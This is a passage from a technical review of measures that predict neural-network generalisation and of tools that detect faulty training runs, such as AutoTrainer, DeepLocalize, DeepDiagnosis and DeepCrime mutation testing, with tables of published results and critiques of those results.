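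The method assumes that the network makes most of its mistakes when its confidence is low. When the network is confident but wrong, the method uses the wrong class as the label, so the image adds almost nothing to the gradient and the method misses the error. Ranking images by uncertainty misses confident errors too.

Xie and colleagues' introductory example shows how serious this can be. A model predicts a number as $cx$, where the true slope was $\theta_s$ in the training data and is $\theta_t$ in the new data. If the invented answers follow the old slope, the gradient is $c - \theta_s$ multiplied by the variance of the new inputs. Xie and colleagues rewrite the first factor as $(c - \theta_t) + (\theta_t - \theta_s)$ and interpret the two parts as the model's error and the difference between the data sets. But these parts cancel when training has succeeded, because $c$ then equals $\theta_s$.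 If the old slope is 2, the new slope is 5 and the model has learned 2, the gradient is zero however wrong the predictions are.

Their theorem does not close this gap. It bounds the difference in loss between two versions of the last layer by the larger of their gradient norms multiplied by the distance between the versions. However, the gradients use the true labels, and two versions with similar losses can both be inaccurate. The case for the method therefore rests on its benchmark results.

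### Forty measures on thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image classifiers. In the main experiment, they varied seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, the training algorithm (the *optimiser*), and *weight decay*, which pulls the weights towards zero. Each setting had three options, which gave $3^7 = 2{,}187$ combinations, all trained on CIFAR-10. They repeated this five times and also trained networks on images of house numbers.

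They stopped each run when the training loss reached about 0.01. With a fixed number of training steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted much of the generalisation gap. A study of gradient norms has the same problem unless it compares networks at the same training loss.

*Sharpness* is how fast the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. Jiang and colleagues measured it as the inverse of the largest disturbance that kept the training error at or below 10%. In the best version, the permitted disturbance of each weight was proportional to the weight's size. The *parameter norm* is the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The *path norm* is found by multiplying the squared weights along each route from an input to an output, adding up the products for all routes and taking the square root. The *spectral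 bound* comes from theory and depends mainly on the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input, multiplied across the layers.

Rescaling a network's weights can change its parameter norm without changing its path norm or its output. Suppose a network's neurons replace negative sums with zero, and it has two routes from input to output, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with weights 1 and 0.5. Its path norm is $\sqrt{36 + 0.25} = 6.02$ and its parameter norm is 3.77. If a developer doubles both first-layer weights and halves both second-layer weights, the output and path norm stay the same, but the parameter norm rises to 4.72.

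The table gives two scores for how well each measure ranked the networks by generalisation gap. The first is Kendall's $\tau$ over all the networks. For the second, $\Psi$, Jiang and colleagues calculated $\tau$ among networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged over all combinations and settings.

| Measure | $\tau$ | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, relative to each weight's size | 0.484 | 0.516 |
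| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Variance of the gradient, end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 |
| Training loss | 0.149 | 0.147 |
| Variance of the gradient, after one pass through the data | 0.070 | 0.098 |
| Parameter norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Distance from the starting weights | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap with random noise of 2 points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

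The second score, $\Psi$, is designed to stop a measure from scoring well by responding to only one influential setting. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that perfectly reflected depth but was otherwise random would have a respectable $\tau$ of 0.362 but a $\Psi$ of only 0.11. The path norm partly fits this description, scoring 0.934 for changes in depth and averaging about 0.21 for the other six settings.

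This study measures how much the gradient varies between batches of training data, rather than the gradient's norm. At the end of training the average gradient is close to zero, so the variance mostly reflects how large the separate gradients still are before they cancel. The variance had a positive score for all seven settings, which makes it one of the more dependable measures, though its scores were moderate. When measured after a single pass through the data, it predicted the generalisation gap less well than the small remaining differences in training loss did, so it would be of little use to a developer who wants to predict the gap early in training.

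The spectral bound correlated strongly with generalisation, but in the wrong direction. In theory, a network with a larger bound might generalise worse, but the networks with larger bounds generalised better, especially when they were deeper. Reversing the measure is unlikely to work for other kinds of network, because the reversed relation depends on depth.

Sharpness was the best of these measures. It had a higher $\Psi$ than the true generalisation gap with added noise but a much lower $\tau$, so it was better at predicting the effect of changing one setting than at ranking very different networks.

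The variance of the gradient may work better in combination with curvature. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, tested a classical formula that estimates the gap from

$$\mathrm{Tr}\big(H^{-1}C\big)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature, $C$ describes how the gradients vary between examples, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. With a single weight, this is the gradient's variance divided by the curvature. For a given amount of noise, a sharper minimum lowers the estimate, because limited data cannot move the solution far where the loss rises steeply. This is the opposite of what the simple rule that flatter minima are better would predict.

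In more than 5,000 networks across 12 designs, approximations of this formula correlated well with the gap only under conditions close to the *neural tangent kernel* regime. This regime is a theoretical limit of very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training. Away from this regime, the correlation disappeared, as expected from Naganuma and colleagues' theory. Exact calculation is also impractical, because even a small eight-layer network would need nearly 200 terabytes of memory.

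### From the average to the worst case

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objects to judging measures by their average performance. A theory that explains generalisation should hold for every change it claims to cover, and an average can hide a kind of change for which the theory is always wrong.

They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and house numbers with different learning rates, widths, depths and amounts of training data. Each comparison used two groups of settings that differed in one respect, such as two layers against three, with ten training runs for each group. For a measure $C$ and a generalisation gap $G$, the *sign-error* over the 100 possible pairs of runs is

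$$\mathrm{SE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \mathrm{sgn}(G' - G)\,\mathrm{sgn}(C' - C)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one. The sign-error is 0 if the measure always predicts which network has the larger gap, 1 if it is always wrong, and about 0.5 if it guesses. Dziugaite and colleagues gave more weight to pairs with a large difference in the gap and discarded differences too small to distinguish from chance.

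Each of the 24 measures had a sign-error of 1 in at least one comparison. Most predicted the effect of training set size well, though some increased with more data when the network was shallow and narrow, while the true generalisation gap fell. Measures based on norms best predicted the effect of the learning rate. None predicted the effect of depth reliably. One of the better measures, a form of flatness, did well when the number of layers rose from three to four but failed completely when it rose from four to five. Changes in width hardly affected the gap, and only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained after the researchers removed those dominated by chance.

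Judging measures by their worst case is severe, because a measure that fails in only one of hundreds of comparisons scores the same as a measure that fails in all of them. The researchers therefore also report the sign-error that each measure stayed below in 90% of comparisons, which is more useful to a developer who can accept an occasional bad choice. On house numbers alone, some measures did quite well by the 90% standard. The worst case matters more to someone who wants to rely on a measure for an untested kind of change.

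The two studies are not directly comparable, because most of the 2019 networks used dropout, unlike those of 2020. Dziugaite and colleagues also pooled the two image collections, which the earlier study had analysed separately. Both studies still found that, on average, the path norm and some measures of flatness predicted generalisation well and spectral measures predicted it poorly.

### Norms that change while performance stays the same

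A ranking uses only the order of the values. Zhang and Louis looked at the values themselves when they trained ResNet-50 on small pictures of clothing and varied either the optimiser or its learning rate. Some of the values changed enormously, although the network's performance barely changed.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
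| Adam, 0.01 | close to 0.1, with rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

The test error was similar in all three cases, but a developer who compared the networks by path norm would conclude that the second was a million times simpler than the first.

The norm also kept changing after the network had fitted all its training data. It continued to rise with Adam at 0.01 and slowly declined with SGD, while the test error stayed on a similar scale. A plausible cause is that training continues to enlarge the class scores, which makes correct training predictions more confident without changing the predicted classes.

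Zhang and Louis also prove that, in networks whose output doesn't depend on the overall scale of their weights, two training schedules can produce the same predictions at every step while the weights grow exponentially under one of them. Any measure that depends on the size of the weights will then differ between the two networks even though their predictions are the same.

Other measures are steadier, but steadiness alone doesn't show that a measure tracks generalisation. One measure from *PAC-Bayes* theory, which gives an upper limit on the error of networks with randomly disturbed weights, varied much less when the optimiser changed. But it had almost the same value for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10. The number of weights was the steadiest measure of all, because the learning rate doesn't affect it.

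One objection is that a good measure should respond to the choice of optimiser, because that choice can affect how well a network generalises. Zhang and Louis agree, but say the measure should change only when the predictions or the test error do. They found similar reversals even in newer versions that correct for scale.

They favour a measure of the functions a design tends to produce, based on the probability that randomly chosen weights would fit the training data. The measure tracked both the difficulty of the data and the benefit of more examples. But it treats two networks of the same design as equal however they were trained, so it can't help a developer choose between two training runs. It also relies on an approximation that leaves out the learning of new features.

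### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Sharpness and the parameter norm may predict generalisation better when used together. In the 2019 study, formulas that merged them reached a $\Psi$ of only about 0.4. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* that these fixed formulas were losing information, so they kept the two measures separate.

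A network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another should have the smaller generalisation gap. The *contradiction rate* is the share of such pairs in which it has the larger gap, so guessing would give about 50%. Pairs in which one network is sharper and the other more complex are excluded because there is no prediction to test.

The researchers measured sharpness for both tiny disturbances of the weights and large ones, which typically changed each weight by half its size. The table includes two of their four measures of complexity, and each cell gives the contradiction rate for tiny disturbances, then for large ones. The *function norm* is the overall size of the class scores on a fixed set of inputs, after subtracting each input's average score. It depends only on the network's outputs, so rearranging the weights without changing those outputs cannot affect it. *Batch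 normalisation* is a common step that keeps activations at a steady scale during training.

| Networks | With parameter norm | With function norm |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 3.5% / 3.0% | 1.2% / 1.5% |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalisation | 49.5% / 3.4% | 4.1% / 1.5% |
| VGG-13, no batch normalisation | 61.0% / 3.0% | 5.4% / 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 39.8% / 7.0% | 40.6% / 9.4% |
| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | 51.0% / 40.0% | 27.7% / 31.3% |
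| Several architectures together | 65.6% / 29.9% | 4.1% / 2.1% |

The size of the disturbance often determined whether a pair of measures worked. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, moving from tiny to large disturbances reduced the share of pairs with contradictions from about half to 3.4%. This may help to explain why earlier studies of sharpness disagreed, since two networks can have the same curvature at a minimum of the loss but very different slopes a little further out.

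The function norm did best when comparisons included networks of different designs. In these comparisons, the parameter norm misordered 30% of pairs even with large disturbances. No combination explained the WideResNet without batch normalisation, and Cheng and colleagues leave open whether explaining it requires better measurements or a third factor.

These results are much better than those of the single measures, but part of the improvement may arise because Cheng and colleagues define the gap as a difference in loss, while the two earlier studies used errors. Doubling all of a network's class scores leaves its predictions unchanged, but it also doubles the function norm and increases the loss on wrong answers. With two classes, the loss on a wrong answer rises from 2.1 to 4.0 when the score difference doubles from 2 to 4. The function norm may therefore predict how confident a network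 is in its mistakes better than how many mistakes it makes. Repeating the analysis with error rates would show whether this is so.

The low contradiction rates also cover only the pairs of networks on which the two measures agree. If one network is sharper and the other more complex, the method does not help a developer choose between them.

### The shape of the features

All these studies concern new data of the same kind as the training data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a network's features will be useful for classes absent from its training data. They freeze the network, train only a new last layer on the new classes and measure the resulting accuracy.

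Their indicators describe the cloud of points that the images of each class form in the layer before the output. The *effective dimension* $D$ is roughly the number of directions in which a class still varies, with more weight on the points that matter most for separating the classes. The *effective radius* $R$ is the spread of the cloud relative to its centre. The *utility* $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, between 0 and 1, is low if the network has compressed the clouds more than the separation requires. (It has nothing to do with the ranking score $\Psi$.) For $P$ classes, theory relates them to the number of random directions needed to keep the classes separable:

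$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R^{-2})}$$

A smaller dimension lowers $N_{\text{crit}}$, which makes the known classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that networks with a smaller dimension performed worse on new classes. They trained networks of several designs on CIFAR-10 until all had test accuracies between 88% and 95%, then tested their features on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Networks with a higher dimension and utility did better, whereas ordinary accuracy predicted performance only weakly and inconsistently. One explanation is that by keeping only what it needs for ten classes, a network discards details that would distinguish others.

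The markers make sense only for trained networks with similar accuracy, because an untrained network also has a very high dimension even though its features generalise poorly.

In a practical test, Chou and colleagues took 20 designs from a public collection that offers two sets of weights for each. The newer weights always have the higher ImageNet accuracy. The two markers pointed to the same set of weights for 14 designs, according to the published table (the text counts 15). Across nine new data sets, choosing by the markers gave the better weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues report 37% for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

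The second figure, 37.22%, seems to come from all 20 designs, since it equals 67 of 180 comparisons. In the published results, the count for ordinary accuracy on the same 126 comparisons is 40, or 32%, so the markers' lead is even larger than it appears.

The markers pointed to the older weights for 13 of the 14 designs. Always choosing the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The markers did better than this only because of one design, WideResNet, for which they correctly pointed to the newer weights. For the largest transformer, they were right in only one of nine comparisons. This test is therefore weaker evidence for the markers than the controlled experiments on CIFAR-10.

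When Chou and colleagues kept the same classes but corrupted the images with noise, pixelation or brightness changes, ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance, though imperfect. The link between low dimension and poor performance did not hold for these images. A developer would need to know which kind of change to expect before choosing an indicator.

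## Detecting broken training runs and bugs in the training code

Most of the networks in the experiments so far had trained properly. A developer with a new training script first needs to know whether the training works, because a wrong loss function or a bad learning rate can ruin a network without causing an error message. Indicators that take little compute are most useful for detecting faults that leave obvious traces in the activations and gradients, but some faults, such as wrong labels, leave almost no trace in either.

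### The faults that developers report

Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, based their catalogue of 92 fault types on 375 faults. They found 149 of these in forum posts and code repositories and 226 in interviews with researchers and practitioners. The two sources give very different pictures:

| Fault | Posts and repositories | Interviews |
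|---|---|---|
| Wrong shape of a tensor (an array of numbers) | 21 | 5 |
| Missing preprocessing of the data | 11 | 22 |
| Wrong use of the programming library | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong preprocessing | 2 | 15 |
| Unsuitable network structure | 1 | 15 |
| Wrong labels in the training data | 1 | 12 |
| Not enough training data | 0 | 14 |

Someone on a forum can often fix a shape error by reading the code, but can do little about bad labels. Some faults described in the interviews were also hard to notice. For example, one developer had loaded images with the colour channels in the wrong position, and the program still ran.

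This difference affects how researchers test fault detectors, because they take most of their buggy programs from forums. In the five benchmarks examined in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, 84% of the faults came from Stack Overflow. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) classifies a selection of 25 faults from one of these benchmarks, Defects4ML. Seven concern settings such as the learning rate, five concern activation functions, and none concerns the quality of the training data. A detector could do well on such a benchmark and still fail to detect wrong labels.

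### How real the benchmark faults are

*Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* compares 305 benchmark faults with the posts and code changes they came from. A fault passes if its buggy code, fix and training data all match the source and the data are realistic. Only 47 faults (15.4%) pass. This standard is somewhat harsh on the 142 faults from SFData, a collection of shape errors for which the training data hardly matter, and only one of them passes. Without SFData, 46 of 163 faults (28%) pass.

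Some of the changes are drastic. In one forum post, a network that predicted the toxicity of chemicals gave zero whenever the right answer was negative, because its output layer replaced negative results with zero. Without the chemical data, the benchmark uses the list of right answers printed in the post, arranged in eight columns, as training data. In another post, a digit classifier had 10% accuracy because its programmer had rescaled the training labels instead of the test images. Correcting this raised accuracy to 95%, but the benchmark's fix also changes the batch size and two activation functions. A tool that reports a faulty activation function would then be scored as correct, even though the original program did not have that fault.

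The researchers also tried to reproduce 90 faults, running each buggy program and its fix 20 times. For shape errors, they did not require matching or realistic data here. They reproduced 49 faults, but most were shape errors that make the program crash. Outside SFData, they reproduced only 20 of 46. In Defects4ML, 11 of 29 attempts failed because the fix brought no statistically significant improvement or made the network worse. The people who first reported these fixes may have trained each version only once and been misled by chance.

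Weak benchmarks also affect later comparisons. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) compares tools on planted faults and on nine real ones from DeepFD, a benchmark in which only two of the 36 faults examined met all four conditions.

### Vanishing gradients, exploding gradients and dead neurons

Training computes gradients from the last layer back to the first, multiplying by one factor per layer. In a network with one neuron per layer, let $a_l$ be the activation in layer $l$, $w_l$ its weight, $z_l$ the weighted sum and $g'$ the slope of the activation function. Then

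$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_n}\,\prod_{l=2}^{n} w_l\, g'(z_l)$$

If each factor is 0.5, the product of 20 of them is about one millionth. The early layers then hardly learn, because each weight changes in proportion to its gradient. This is called a *vanishing gradient*. If each factor is 1.5, the product is about 3,300, and the early weights change by huge amounts. This is called an *exploding gradient*, and it can produce values too large for the computer to store, which then appear as infinity or NaN ("not a number").

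Small factors are common with the *sigmoid*, an activation function that maps any weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. Its slope is never more than 0.25, so even a weight of 2 gives a factor of at most 0.5. At a weighted sum of 5, the slope is 0.007. Neurons stuck in such flat regions are called *saturated*.

The *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero, avoids this problem for positive sums because its slope there is 1. For negative sums, its slope is 0. Suppose a neuron has two inputs between 0 and 1, both with a weight of 1, and a constant of −3. Its sum is never above −1, so its output and its own gradient are zero for every input, and training cannot repair it directly. One oversized step from a high learning rate can leave a neuron in this state, which is known as *dying ReLU*.

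An uncovered neuron points to a defect only when it is dead, meaning that it outputs 0 on all the training data. Such a neuron has learned nothing useful, whereas one that an ordinary test suite leaves uncovered may respond to something the suite lacks. With a threshold of 0 and the whole training set as the test suite, the share of dead ReLU neurons is exactly 1 minus neuron coverage. A few dead neurons do little harm, since a developer could delete them without changing any prediction on the training data. If too many die, however, the network can no longer separate the classes.

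In *AUTOTRAINER*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues trained a 34-layer digit classifier 100 times with the same script. Dying ReLU occurred in 80 runs, which averaged 11.35% accuracy, about what a network would get by calling every image a 1. The other 20 runs averaged 85.34%. A developer who trained the network only once would have had a one-in-five chance of missing the problem.

### Alarms during training

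AutoTrainer is a program that checks these values every few steps while a network trains. If it finds a problem, it changes a setting and restarts the training. Its default rules are:

| Problem | Signal | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing gradient | Gradient norm in the first hidden layer, and its ratio to the norm in the last layer | Norm at most 0.0001 and ratio at most 0.001 |
| Exploding gradient | The same ratio, or NaN in any layer | Ratio at least 70, or any NaN |
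| Dying ReLU | Share of neurons with a gradient of zero | At least 70% |
| Oscillating loss | Number of swings of at least 0.03, relative to the number of iterations | At least 20% |
| Slow convergence | Change in accuracy from one iteration to the next | Never more than 0.01 |

When all the factors in the chain are equal, ten factors of 0.5 bring the ratio below 0.001, and eleven factors of 1.5 bring it above 70.

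The first three alarms also go off only if training accuracy is still below its target. Without this condition, the monitor could flag a fully trained network as broken, because both kinds of network can have small gradients.

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoTrainer on 495 models, 262 of which had training problems. It detected all 316 problems and raised no false alarms on the 233 healthy models. It repaired 309 of the problems, and the average accuracy of the repaired models rose from 32% to 80%.

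The perfect detection rate applies only to runs in which the problem appeared. Because problems appear at random, the researchers repeated the training until each problem had occurred, and used those runs. A single monitored run may therefore miss a faulty script. They also chose the alarm levels by testing different values on 100 models, apparently from the same collection. Still, no false alarms in 233 healthy models is a strong result, and most of the alarm levels had some room for error. For exploding gradients, any level between 40 and 100 gave perfect results.

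*DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) describes a tool that tries to find the faulty layer as well. The tool records the average output, weight and gradient in every layer. It raises an alarm if an average becomes infinite or NaN, is zero in more than a quarter of the iterations, or stays the same for 50 iterations. It also checks whether the loss and accuracy have stopped improving.

On 40 buggy programs, DeepLocalize detected 34 faults and correctly located 21. The programs were written with the Keras library, which has three simple checks that stop training when the loss becomes NaN or when the loss or accuracy stops improving. Together, these checks detected 32 faults. Looking inside the network helped locate the faults but hardly improved detection, and it took about ten times as long (1,024 seconds on average, compared with 101 for the three checks).

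All 40 programs were buggy, so a tool that flagged every program would have scored 40 out of 40. Some of the bugs also had little effect on performance. One program had 90% accuracy both before and after its fix, and in another the fix lowered accuracy from 91% to 86%. The benchmark's makers had also shortened the training or removed some of the data in several of the buggy programs, which can cause poor performance even without the reported bug.

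### Why a tool does well on one collection and badly on another

*DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2021) added checks for dead neurons, saturated neurons and outputs that cannot match the target values. It raises an alarm if more than 70% of a layer's ReLU neurons are inactive, or if more than half of a layer's neurons receive input sums below −5 or above 5. The output check would catch a fault like the one in the toxicity model, whose target values included negative numbers that its output layer could not produce. One version of DeepLocalize had missed a fault of this kind.

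DeepDiagnosis then uses 24 rules to choose among seven kinds of advice, such as changing the loss function or the learning rate. To judge the learning rate, it divides the norm of the change in a layer's weights by the norm of the weights and checks whether the ratio is about 0.001. If the weights have a norm of 10 and the change in one step has a norm of 0.5, the ratio is 0.05, which suggests that the learning rate is too high.

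In one example, a programmer had built a yes-or-no classifier with a single output and applied *softmax*, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. With only one score $s$, softmax always gives

$$p = \frac{e^s}{e^s} = 1$$

whatever the input. Its slope is zero, so no gradient reaches the earlier layers. DeepDiagnosis found the error after 35 seconds and advised changing the activation function. DeepLocalize pointed to a numerical error after two seconds but could not suggest a fix. AutoTrainer diagnosed dying ReLU, tried several repairs and gave up after 496 seconds. Its diagnosis was understandable, since both faults produce gradients of zero, but replacing the ReLU neurons could not help.

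The tools' detection rates also depended heavily on where the buggy models came from. UMLAUT is another debugging tool.

| Tool | 53 models, mostly from forums and repositories | 203 models from AutoTrainer's collection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDiagnosis | 46 | 138 |
| DeepLocalize | 45 | 191 |
| UMLAUT | 26 | 72 |
| AutoTrainer | 24 | all, in its own study |

AutoTrainer found every problem in its own collection but fewer than half of the buggy models in the other. One reason is that it supports only classifiers, while some of the other models predict numbers. DeepDiagnosis did worse than DeepLocalize on AutoTrainer's models despite checking for more symptoms. Part of this difference may be because DeepDiagnosis was counted more strictly, since Wardat and colleagues describe the 138 as models for which it also gave the right location and repair. They report these separately for the 53 models,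 where DeepDiagnosis found the right location for 34 and the right repair for 28. The comparison includes only buggy models, so it does not show how often a tool would interrupt a healthy run.

*An Automated Monitoring and Repairing System for DNN Training* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) presents a later version of AutoTrainer that also checks for unnormalised data and for output activations and loss functions that do not suit the task. In a test on 701 models, it detected all 506 problems, which were spread across 422 of the models, and again raised no false alarms. It checks the output activation and loss function by comparing the script's settings with the task and checking accuracy, so these checks do not depend on gradients. Such faults may be easier to find by reading the settings than by interpreting the network's internal values.

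### Faults that let training run smoothly

DeepDiagnosis did not flag a program whose training and validation data may have overlapped, because such overlap makes a network look better than it is. It also gave no correct advice for two models in which a dropout layer switched off 80% of the neurons. Wardat and colleagues did not design DeepLocalize to find a shortage of data, an unrepresentative training set or an unsuitable number of layers.

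Wrong labels are another of these faults. Large networks can memorise even random labels, so the training looks healthy and none of the alarms would go off. Held-out data may not reveal the fault either. If the labellers called every mule a donkey in both the training and test sets, a network that learned their mistake would appear accurate. Someone would have to check the labels to find the fault.

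### Whether an unstable run gives a worse network

A sudden jump in the loss or gradient norm may mean that training is about to fail, or it may pass without lasting harm. Zhang and colleagues trained a 20-layer digit classifier 100 times with one script that tended to cause an oscillating loss. The timing of the problem made more difference than whether it occurred:

| Epoch (pass through the training data) when the problem appeared | Runs | Average accuracy |
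|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 50 | 90.4% |
| 10–19 | 9 | 89.8% |
| 20–29 | 8 | 86.9% |
| 30–49 | 4 | 86.0% |
| Never | 29 | 90.5% |

Early instability did not predict a worse network. Late instability was associated with a drop of about four points, perhaps because training had less time to recover, but this group had only 12 runs.

A training script can be faulty even when its runs are stable. Changing the settings raised accuracy to 97.7%, so the 29 runs without an alarm, which used the same poor settings, were also well below what the network could achieve.

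Developers of large language models also watch for spikes in the loss and gradient norm, but results from a small digit classifier may not apply to these models. Even in a small network, a high gradient norm doesn't always mean that the weights changed a lot. Many training programs use *gradient clipping*, which reduces gradients above a fixed limit to that limit before the weights change. If a developer records the norm before clipping, the log can show a large spike even though clipping limited the change in the weights. AutoTrainer's rule for oscillation would also not flag a single spike, because it requires repeated swings.

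### Planting faults to test the tests

*Mutation testing* checks whether a finished test suite can detect faults planted on purpose, whereas monitors look for faults during training. *DeepMutation* (2018) introduces ways to plant faults in the training data, in the training program or directly in a trained network. A later tool, DeepCrime, plants faults that imitate those developers have reported. *DeepMetis* (2021) reports that DeepCrime's designers proposed 35 kinds of change and implemented 24. The changes affect the training data, settings, activation functions, loss function and other parts of training. DeepCrime makes each change before training, so each mutant is a network trained with the fault.

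In ordinary software, a test suite *kills* a mutant if at least one test gives a different result from the original program. That rule would not work for networks trained from scratch. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, two correctly trained CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting weights disagreed on about 31% of the test images. Even an unchanged training program would therefore count as killed if it were rerun with different starting weights.

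A fair test therefore trains the original and the mutant many times and compares their accuracies on the test suite. Suppose the original averages 98.5% and the mutant 98.3%, and accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 points for both. With one run of each, chance alone would put the mutant at least 0.2 points behind about a quarter of the time. With 20 runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

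$$0.2\,\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{20}+\tfrac{1}{20}} \approx 0.06$$

so a gap of 0.2 points is more than three standard errors and unlikely to be chance. With enough runs, however, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. A mutant should therefore count as killed only if the difference is also large relative to the variation between runs. Here it is one standard deviation, which is a large effect.

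Jordan found that most of the variation between runs came from the limited number of test images. A larger test suite reduces that variation and will tend to kill more mutants, even if its images are no more diverse.

DeepCrime scores a test suite separately for each kind of planted fault and then averages the scores. It uses the training data as the standard, assuming that a network is most sensitive to the inputs it learned from. If the training data expose eight versions of a fault and the test suite exposes six of those, the suite scores 75% for that kind of fault.

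These mutants imitate only some real faults. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* reports that DeepCrime could reproduce 62 (20%) of the 305 benchmark faults. Most of the others were shape errors or came from programs written for a library that DeepCrime doesn't support. Excluding those two groups raises the share to 43%. Each benchmark fault also contained 1.8 separate defects on average, whereas DeepCrime plants one at a time.

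Kim and colleagues used 101 DeepCrime mutants of a CIFAR-10 classifier in their dispute over NeuraL Coverage. The ordinary test set killed 44. They then altered test images with adversarial methods, without changing any of the original network's predictions, and this set killed 46. A difference of two is too small to show that the altered images are better, but the usual standard, which counts new wrong predictions, would give them no value.

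The experiment did not test whether test suites with higher coverage kill more mutants. Kim and colleagues point out that studies of coverage have focused on adversarial examples and hardly looked at mistakes in code or settings.
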